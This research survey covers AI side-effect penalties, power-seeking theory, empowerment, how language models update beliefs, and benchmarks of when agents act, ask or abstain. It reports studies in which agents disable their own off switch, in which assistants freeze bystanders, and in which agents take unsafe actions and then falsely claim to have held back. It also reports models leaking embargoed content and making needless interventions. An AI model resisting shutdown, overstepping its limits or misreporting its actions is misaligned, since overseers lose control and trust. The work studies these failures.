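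The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested several combinations of the two in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares, and scored the desired behavior 1 and the undesired behavior 0. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, agents using relative reachability took the dish off the belt and scored 0. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty gave the agents a reason to prevent it.

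The problem disappears if the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, because the person would have eaten the sushi even then. But this "inaction" baseline can make an agent undo its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a lasting deviation from the baseline. Agents with a discounted penalty (γ below 1) rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

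A "stepwise" baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by reversing it. This baseline can also remove the incentive to make useful corrections. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a door to go to a shop. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, but after that a broken vase is the default outcome, so it has no reason to close the door.

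### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's method, attainable utility preservation, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Q_i(s, a) be how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the agent's reward is:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

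The agent learns each Q_i and compares its value for acting with its value for doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of these changes divided by the agent's total ability to achieve the goals, so it does not depend on the scale of the goals.

In the room with the box, suppose the auxiliary goals are to have the box in the centre, the box in the top left corner, and the agent in the bottom row. Each is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it. Pushing the box against the top wall makes the first goal impossible and incurs a penalty of λ/3. Pushing it from there into the top right corner makes the second goal impossible, which is one of the two that remain, and incurs a further penalty of λ/2.

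Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random and tested agents in five gridworlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. An agent using the full version of their method did none of these things, and it did not undo a rescue or block a pallet on its way to a person. This agent had a perfect model of its surroundings and looked nine steps ahead. A version without the model still disabled the off switch.

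In the crate gridworld, five random goals were enough, which suggests that actions that damage the ability to pursue one goal often damage many others. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the pursuit of every auxiliary goal, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, which is negative. This kind of freezing comes partly from how simulations end.

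The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues instead pays the agent a bonus for being able to do another job after the present one:

bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × E[γ^max(N_i, N_i′)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, which is to reach one particular state. N_i is the number of steps needed to reach that state from the current state, and N_i′ is the number needed from the inaction baseline. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Because of the maximum, the agent gets no extra credit for making a future task easier than it would have been by default.

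With γ = 1 and every state equally likely to be the next goal, the agent gets a final bonus of β/3 for leaving the box against a wall and β/9 for leaving it in a corner. Each bonus equals β minus the relative reachability penalty, and the two methods create the same incentives whenever actions have predictable results. Suppose a person will push the box into a corner unless the agent blocks them. Without the baseline, the agent could raise its bonus from β/9 to β by blocking the person, but with the baseline it gets β/9 either way.

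In the experiments, agents without the baseline interfered with the sushi in every episode, while agents with it never interfered and left no boxes stuck. These agents calculated the bonus exactly, which took too much memory in a puzzle with three boxes. An agent that approximated the bonus with a neural network left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck in that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. The proof that the method removes the incentive to interfere covers only environments without randomness.

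### A harder test

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a less predictable test from Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid comes alive or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent has to create some patterns or remove others. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the agent's reward, and some levels contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random. The side-effect score compares the final grid with what would have happened without the agent.

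Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels with spawners where the task was to remove patterns, the average results, as fractions of the maximum, were:

| Weight of the penalty | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
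| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A small penalty made agents suppress the yellow cells, because new growth counted as a change from the starting state. A large penalty made agents do almost nothing, which earned them the near-perfect safety score in the last row. A side-effect score therefore means little without the task score.

Attainable utility preservation did better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images collected during random exploration. When the task was to create patterns near spawners, the agent earned 11% more reward than an agent without a penalty and caused 61% fewer side effects. When the task was to remove patterns, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. The simple penalty protected the green patterns better in the removal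 task and in the static levels with more green cells, but it lost more reward. With a large enough λ, the agent again stopped moving.

Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, four or eight goals worked worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. The main tests used the same levels the agents had trained on.

Toy environments are good at revealing bad incentives, because one clear case of an agent putting a vase back on a belt shows that a penalty can cause this behavior. They cannot show that a penalty has no other faults, since designers test only for the faults they have thought of. They also cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would freeze or interfere in an office or on a company's servers.

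*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to any scoring function and adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, while the agent is running. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques for keeping an error rate near a chosen level, and provides guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is a better basis for choosing λ than trying values until the agent behaves well. But a low rate still allows an occasional disaster that no later adjustment to λ can undo.

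### Whose options

All these methods measure what the agent itself can do, so an agent that preserves its options may be preserving its power over people. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) argues that in certain environments, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose one path leads to a choice between two outcomes and another leads to a third outcome. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so the agent has a 2/3 chance of preferring the path with the choice.

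Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, generalizes the idea. By Tarsney's simplest definition, an agent gains power when it can still bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some new ones. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the range of distributions expands in every direction, such an agent is almost certain to choose that position, and will accept some loss or risk to reach it.

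Free information never shrinks this range, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney links this to Good's theorem. On this definition, an agent therefore gains power by asking the database's owner for an answer, and also by taking control of the owner's server. The definition explains why both are useful to the agent, but not why only taking control of the server is alarming.

Tarsney also accepts that the theory may predict little. Most real choices close some options while opening others, and no measure of power that ignores an agent's goals can rank every pair of positions. The theory is more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a case in which the action that leads to more power, by the paper's own measure, is less likely to be optimal. *Instrumental convergence and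 power-seeking* (2026) adds that even if power is useful for many goals, agents will not necessarily pursue it, because an agent has several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the others for power.

That objection is reasonable for agents that would want power only as a means. It is less reassuring about an agent whose designers reward it directly for its own options, because power is then one of its goals. Relative reachability limits this problem by giving no credit for options beyond the baseline, but it does not penalise gaining them. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's off-switch test, doing nothing led to shutdown, so an agent that disabled the switch had more options than the baseline and incurred no penalty. Attainable utility preservation therefore penalises gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can also discourage an agent from making changes that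 people want.

Counting the agent's gains does not protect other people's options. If the database agent changes the owner's password, the owner can no longer get in. But the penalty is small, because the agent could change the password back at any time and so its own abilities are almost the same.

### Widening a person's options

Another approach is to measure what a person can do. Empowerment is the mutual information between someone's actions and the later state of the world, meaning how much the later state reveals about which action they took:

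I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a person chooses at random among four directions and each leads to a different square, their empowerment over one step is 2 bits. It falls to 1.5 bits if boxes block two of the directions, and to 0 if boxes block all four.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to language models that suggest code. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing something predictable, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real choice begins. To build the training data, they took finished programs, cut each at a random point and kept the longest continuation of i tokens (short pieces of text) for which:

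−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

P is the probability that a language model assigns to the continuation. In the simulations η was 0.32, so P had to stay above about 0.80. If the next four tokens had probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the assistant would learn to suggest the first three, whose joint probability is 0.81, and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The method raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained on the same programs without this stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people, using a looser threshold. About 78% said they would prefer the new assistant to an untrained model limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The results for stopping at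 the right moment are encouraging, but the study covered only two short programming problems, and a language model wrote the training programs.

Predictability is also a poor guide to whether an action is safe. Ellis and colleagues suggest that other assistants could automatically take actions that a person would predictably take. If owners delete 95% of old database copies, deletion passes the 0.80 threshold, however bad it would be to lose one of the other 5%. The rule ignores the stakes, which made asking the owner worthwhile. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a separate method, which uses the text of an agent's interactions to estimate the agent's own influence. Such estimates may help overseers notice an agent gaining power. This matters because training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would produce a power-seeking agent, as Ellis and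 colleagues warn.

Empowering one person can also disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated gridworlds. They trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with the random assistant.

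| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants focused on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The other assistants expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze them. The rates also depend on which baseline the assistant is compared with. In some layouts the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there. This counts as a loss when the baseline is a random assistant, which might have moved the box by accident, but it would not if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

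Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment. It made no significant difference to the bystander in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. Empowerment also doesn't account for which options a person has. A bystander who loses the one route they need and gains another they will never use may keep the same score, so an assistant trying to protect people's options still needs to find out which ones they care about.

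## Experiments on how language models' beliefs move

An agent that tries to find out what people care about has to revise its beliefs properly when they tell it. Researchers can measure a language model's credences indirectly, by asking it for probabilities or estimating them from what it writes, and then see how they change. They can check these changes without knowing the right answers by testing for the martingale property, which holds when the expected change in a credence is zero.

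He and colleagues turn this into a regression. They record a model's credence before and after an update, do this for many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in credence = M × prior credence + constant + error

The slope M is their Martingale Score. If the expected change is zero at every prior credence, the slope should be zero apart from chance. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, the gap between a credence of 0.3 and one of 0.8 grows by 0.05 on average. A negative slope means high credences tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which is a sign of overreaction, because a model that moves too far one way tends to move back later.

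The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a different test in 2021. It compares how far an agent's credences move with how much uncertainty the agent loses:

movement = Σ (new credence − old credence)²

uncertainty = 1 − Σ credence²

Both sums run over the possible answers to a question. If the martingale property holds, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Before the database agent asks the owner, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.05² − 0.95² = 0.095. Its uncertainty falls by an average of 0.024 over the owner's two possible answers, and its movement also averages 0.024. An agent that becomes certain of whatever the owner says loses all 0.095 of its uncertainty, but its movement averages 0.257, which exceeds that fall by 0.162 because the agent overreacts.

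An agent that ignored the owner would pass both tests, since its credence would never move. Even an agent that conditionalizes perfectly can fail them. Suppose that when the agent's credence is 0.05, someone actually needs the copy 20% of the time. The owner will answer "needed" more often than the agent expects, so its credence will rise by 0.038 on average. The martingale property concerns how an agent expects its own credence to change, while the tests measure how it actually changes. The two match only if the agent's starting credences are accurate on average.

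### Reasoning without new data

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains. The models forecast events, judged disputed value questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They reasoned step by step and were either told to be critical of their prior opinion, told to argue only for it, or given no special instruction. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instruction.

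The mean slope for a single step of reasoning was 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 for the value questions. If every step had the forecasting slope, a gap of 0.20 between two credences would grow to about 0.29 in ten steps. Telling the models to be critical hardly helped. All three negative slopes came from paper review when the models were told to argue only for the prior opinion, although that instruction should have increased entrenchment. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

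More entrenched set-ups tended to make worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Set-ups with a slope near zero scored slightly better than 0.25, while those with a slope of about 0.04 scored worse. This is evidence against the harmless explanation that the slopes were positive because the models began too cautiously and reasoning made them rightly more confident. He and colleagues did not find the same link in paper review.

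The way they measured belief leaves more room for doubt. A judge model, GPT-4o, read a complete chain of reasoning and filled in a probability after each step. They told it to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the numbers partly reflect how convincing the judge found the reasoning. The judge could also see the conclusion while scoring the first step. If that first score already included a tenth of the coming change, even a perfectly rational reasoner could have a slope of about 0.02, assuming variances of 0.04 for prior credences and 0.01 for changes. The judge's scores correlated well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72), but that agreement would not reveal this problem, because the humans did the same task.

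### Noise that looks like overreaction

Random errors in measuring belief push the slope the other way. Suppose the judge's first score is too high by chance. Its next score will probably be closer to the truth, so the model's credence will appear to fall even if it has not changed. A first score that is too low will similarly be followed by an apparent rise. If V is the variance of the true prior credences and σ² is the variance of the errors, a rational agent's measured slope tends towards:

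−σ² / (V + σ²)

If the true variance is 0.04 and the noise variance is 0.01, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2, so a perfectly rational agent would appear to overreact badly.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct for this by using an earlier measurement. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are three successive measurements of a credence, their corrected slope is:

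M = Cov(b₃ − b₂, b₁) / Cov(b₂, b₁)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The error in b₁ is unrelated to the errors in b₂ and b₃, so it no longer creates a false relationship. Noise also adds 2σ² to the movement at each step, because each measured change contains two errors. Akke and colleagues estimate this amount from how strongly successive changes reverse each other, and subtract it.

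They checked the corrections on 300 simulated runs of a rational agent whose credences they observed with noise. The corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. The method assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which may not be true of a judge with a lasting bias. The correction for movement may also remove some real overreaction, because overreaction also makes successive changes reverse each other.

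He and colleagues did not correct for noise, but independent errors cannot explain the positive slopes they found and would have made entrenchment look weaker than it was. For example, if V was 0.04 and σ² was 0.002, a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.09.

### Reacting to new data

Akke and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan experiments in chemistry and biology. In one task, a model looked for the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients and reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, it chose five combinations and then received their real results from an existing dataset. The analysis of beliefs covered 1,350 campaigns on six of the seven datasets, leaving out one whose options were too hard to score.

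A judge model read the reasoning from each round and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to belong to the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the options the tested model selected, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.76. In every round, the corrected slope was negative and the excess movement was positive, even when the researchers replaced the names of chemicals with generic labels or disguised the whole task as a choice among things like cars, trees and birds. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as they did later.

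Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data. They also found that the beliefs were overconfident, but could not tell whether the models or the judge caused this. Overconfident starting beliefs can produce a negative slope even when the updating is correct. If the database agent had a credence of 0.05 in cases where the true frequency was 20%, and 0.95 where it was 80%, conditionalizing on the owner's answers would give a slope of about −0.08. The large first movement fits this explanation as well as it fits overreaction. In either case, an overseer could predict which way the models' beliefs would move.

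The models were also poor at choosing what to learn. Their reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but they mostly selected combinations close to ones they had already tested. How strongly a model said it intended to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare its choices were, and correlated only weakly with how many new options they covered. The intention seems to have affected the choices, since 94% of the exploratory ideas named at least one option that the model then selected, but the resulting experiments did not reduce uncertainty very much.

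Telling the models in the prompt to consider uncertainty made no difference. A statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each combination helped somewhat. When Akke and colleagues also removed the table of past results from the prompt, so the models could use those results only through the tool, the models' choices became about as exploratory as those of a standard statistical method. The researchers attribute the problem to "context-stickiness", a tendency to stay close to whatever data is already in the prompt. Removing the table did not clearly improve the models' overall results, perhaps because some tasks reward local search.

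### Whether the two findings conflict

A model can entrench its beliefs while reasoning and still overreact to new data. The database agent could lower its credence from 0.05 to 0.02 overnight by reasoning alone, without opening a file, then raise it to 0.90 when the owner answered "needed", although its original credence of 0.05 justified a rise to only 0.32. Akke and colleagues studied responses to new data, while He and colleagues studied changes during reasoning. But the two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of belief, and only one corrected for noise. To show that the arrival of data explains the difference in their results, researchers would have to test the same models on the same questions, alternating between reasoning and new data.

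Other experiments with new data give mixed results. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) had Qwen3-32B forecast a random series and revise its forecasts as each value arrived. When the model raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it, which again indicates overreaction. The effect was strongest when changes in the series soon faded and weakest when they were permanent. By contrast, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an earlier study, *EvolveCast*, which gave models news about forecasting questions and compared their updates with those of human forecasters on the Metaculus website. *EvolveCast* reported that the models' updates tended to be too small, though its main text did not directly compare their size with that of the human updates.

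The strength of the evidence may explain part of the difference. In experiments where people draw inferences from cards, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Akke and colleagues cite a study in which language models also overreacted to weak signals. A few noisy results from a large search space are weak evidence about the best combination, whereas a news report can nearly settle a forecasting question.

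Models get the direction of a belief change right more reliably than its size. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model estimated patients' risk of needing a ventilator. Slightly, moderately and much worse breathing measurements raised its estimate by an average of 16, 31 and 45 percentage points, and the direction was right in at least 97% of cases. But the estimate moved by different amounts for worsening and improving evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models came close to Bayesian updating by default, but gave too little weight to weak evidence that contradicted stronger earlier evidence.

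### How much evidence a belief stands for

Since the martingale tests cannot detect an agent that ignores evidence, researchers also need to measure how readily beliefs respond to it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open-weight models past coin tosses, either as a complete record or as a summary of the counts. They then added 16 new tosses and used the models' reactions to calculate how much weight the original belief carried, measured in tosses. An ideal Bayesian would give 64 past tosses a weight of 64 in either form. The models gave them a weight of 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary, and the largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

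Suppose that 32 of a coin's first 64 tosses land heads, and then 12 of the next 16 do. After the first 64 tosses, an observer who began with no opinion about the coin should put the probability of heads at 0.50, and the next 16 should raise it to 0.55. An observer who treated the first 64 tosses as only 9 would also start at 0.50 but would raise it to 0.65, and one who treated them as 151 would raise it from 0.50 to 0.52.

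When a model first wrote out the counts as part of its reasoning, it gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models followed the written count even when it was wrong, so an early counting mistake would carry over into later updates. This matters for agents that replace old messages with summaries to save space. The database agent should record its evidence along with its credence. If it notes only that its credence is 0.05, it will not know later whether that figure came from a guess or from a week of checking.

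### Beliefs that should not move

Researchers can also look for changes in belief when a model has learned nothing. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while seeing their earlier answers. The researchers calculated each model's probabilities directly from its outputs, so they did not need a judge. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had found violations of the martingale property in artificial tasks and concluded that language models' learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that in ordinary question answering, the violation may be mostly temporary.

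A model's beliefs can be stable but inaccurate. On one set of questions, Llama's repeated answers gave the right result 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once in the usual way. When the sequence started with five answers that the model had produced independently, accuracy returned to 78% and the drift decreased. Training the models to make their early answers match their later ones reduced the drift further but did not always make their probabilities better calibrated.

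Rearranging evidence should not change a belief either. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the position of a piece of evidence had little effect on two recent models, equivalent to moving a credence of 0.50 to about 0.515 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.53 for Claude Opus 5. This is encouraging, but a model can be unaffected by the order of its evidence and still give all of it too much weight. The newest model in Akke and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, so neither of the two main studies shows whether models released since mid-2026 still overreact or become entrenched.

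### Consistency between forecasts

A model's credences can also conflict at a single moment. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns, each in a separate conversation, and calculated the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against them. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.82 to the two combined, so a bookmaker could make a sure profit of about 0.011 per unit staked. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

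The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, but the differences in accuracy were much smaller. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

The consistency check closest to the martingale property tests whether a model's credence in a claim equals the weighted average of its conditional credences, as the law of total probability requires. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this test to seven frontier models and found that their coherence varied by a factor of about 4.5. On some questions the incoherence persisted, which was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. Longer reasoning was not associated with less incoherence.

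Making forecasts more consistent does not always make them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news several related questions about each event. They then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. This cut several measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers made them fully consistent but improved the score by only 2.8%. An untrained model also made them fully consistent, but the score got 4% worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced one measure of inconsistency by 15%, although the model became less consistent about claims and their negations.

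### When the stakes change the belief

How bad it would be to lose the database copy should affect the agent's choice, but not its credence that someone needs the copy. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families keep their probability estimates independent of the stakes. The researchers first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence along with the consequences of each action, and asked for a probability and a decision.

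In one case, giving a student unnecessary support has a loss of 100, and failing to prevent a dropout has a loss of 1,000. The model should offer support if its credence in a dropout is at least 100/1,100, or 1/11. The threshold is the same as in the database example because the ratio between the two losses is the same.

These models give varying answers to the same prompt, so the two stated probabilities will differ somewhat anyway. Yamin and colleagues measured this variation by repeating the prompts and allowed for it. Mentioning the stakes still shifted the models' stated beliefs by 0.10 to 0.27, depending on the model and the style of prompt. A shift of 0.10 could raise the database agent's stated probability from 0.05 to 0.15 and lead it to keep the copy, even though the threshold of 1/11 already accounts for the possible loss. The experiment measured only the size of the shifts, so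 it does not show whether higher stakes generally made the models more cautious.

When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just stated. Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to keep its original belief and choose the action that followed from it. After training on short answers, the shifts in belief fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Training with written-out calculations improved the decisions more. After it, three of the larger models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases on familiar types of problem, but they made more mistakes when the consequences were presented in an unfamiliar way.

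These results may not apply to frontier models, which Yamin and colleagues describe as imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers. For a small model, an overseer should ask for the credence together with the decision and check that they match, because a credence the model gave before it knew the stakes may be a poor guide to what it will do.

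## Experiments on when language-model agents ask, wait or commit

Researchers can give a model a job and record whether it acts, asks a question or holds back, instead of asking it for its credence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentAbstain* with 17 models in 42 simulated environments, which had tools for jobs such as booking travel, sending emails and managing files. In half of the jobs, the right response was to abstain, which means to withhold the action and say so, either by refusing or by asking for clarification.

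Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that the new booking is possible before it cancels the old one. In one task of this kind, seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real user without a flight.

If every job had been a trap like this, an agent that refused everything would have scored 100%. Liu and colleagues therefore built the jobs in 263 pairs. The two jobs in a pair differ in one detail, such as a contradiction in the instructions, that makes it wrong to go ahead with one of them. An agent passes the pair only if it does the job it should do and abstains from the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability p passes with probability p(1 −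 p), which is at most 25%.

The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs, and the average across models was 45.7%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the jobs they should have done but only 59.1% of those they should have held back from. Within each model, success on one job in a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other (the average correlation was −0.10), so a model's ability to finish jobs is a poor guide to whether it will hold back.

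The two leading models had almost the same score, but Gemini was right in 90.5% of the jobs it should have done and 65.4% of those it should have abstained from, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. Suppose that failing to do a safe job loses 10 and doing an unsafe one loses 100, as with the database copy, and that every failure to abstain ends in the unsafe action. If half of all jobs are unsafe, as in the test, Gemini loses 17.8 per job on average and Opus loses 11.7. If only 5% are unsafe, Gemini loses 2.6 and Opus 3.3. Opus is the better choice only when more than about 9% of jobs are unsafe, a threshold that cannot be worked out from the paired score alone.

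Some reasons for abstaining were much easier for the models to act on than others.

| What should stop the agent | Average share of pairs passed |
|---|---|
| A tool is missing or fails | 61% |
| The consequences are out of proportion to the request | 46% |
| Information is missing, ambiguous or conflicting | 40% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |

According to the theory of irreversible choice, an agent has more reason to hold back when it cannot undo an action. But the models did not abstain more reliably when a job would change something in the environment. They correctly abstained in 58.5% of those jobs, compared with 61.8% of jobs that only called for a report. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models do not treat a change to the world as a reason for extra care. The result is weaker evidence about irreversible actions, since some changes, such as writing a new file,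 are easy to undo.

In some jobs, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. For example, one document's file data gave its version as 2024, while an official registry gave 2025. In 74% of the cases where models failed to abstain from such jobs, they had already seen the warning sign, so more checking would not have helped much. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking some material as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

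Some failures to abstain did no damage. In 17.8% of the jobs where the models should have abstained, they took no critical action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. In another 19.7%, they went ahead with the action. In the remaining failures, 2.6% of these jobs, they took the action and then claimed to have held back, which is the most dangerous failure because the user has no reason to look for damage.

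Language models generated the jobs and environments, but three people each checked 100 pairs and rated 94–98% of them as well designed. GPT-5.4 judged the final responses and was also one of the models tested. The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later releases have surpassed them, so the scores may not hold for current models.

### Asking only when the answer matters

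An agent that asked about everything would rarely do an unsafe job, but it would soon exhaust its user's patience. Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate what each question is worth before it asks. If y is a possible answer to question q, and c is the cost of the question to the user, the net value is:

Net value of q = Σ P(y) × max EU(A | y) − max EU(A) − c

This is the value of information from Good's theorem with the cost of asking subtracted.

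The model first writes down a probability for each thing the user might want. It then considers several questions, each with a fixed set of answers, and predicts how likely each answer is and how each answer would change its probabilities and best action. It asks the question with the highest net value, updates its probabilities on the answer, and repeats. It acts once no question has a positive net value.

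Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains: guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending a flight, and shopping online from a request with details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 and a correct animal 1. With the same penalty per question, an agent using the method kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. A fixed threshold does not depend on how much a mistake would lose, so it requires no more confidence for a diagnosis than for an animal guess.

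The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the experimenters had tuned the alternatives separately for each task and cost. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's average payoffs in the animal and disease games.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
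| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking was 0.20, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate estimates would never expect to do worse than that, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. The loss of 0.96 suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were less accurate for diseases, where the payoffs were largest. The formula also needs a value for the penalty, c, which the experimenters chose instead of measuring how much effort people put into answering.

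Some questions are worth nothing even if they take no effort to answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, imagine a group choosing an apartment when one of its preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever the preference turns out to be, the agent should choose it without asking. They tested models on problems about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching people, with three possible responses:

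- **Act** if some option is acceptable under every possibility.
- **Ask** if each possibility has an acceptable option but they have none in common.
- **Propose relaxing a constraint** if no option meets all the requirements.

As in AgentAbstain, the problems came in pairs, and a small difference between the two determined whether the model should act or intervene by asking a question or proposing a change. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of 4,320 problems and got both problems in a pair right 85.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were needless interventions. It intervened in 14% of the problems where it should have acted, but erred in less than 1% of those where it should have intervened. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, of which 468 were needless interventions.

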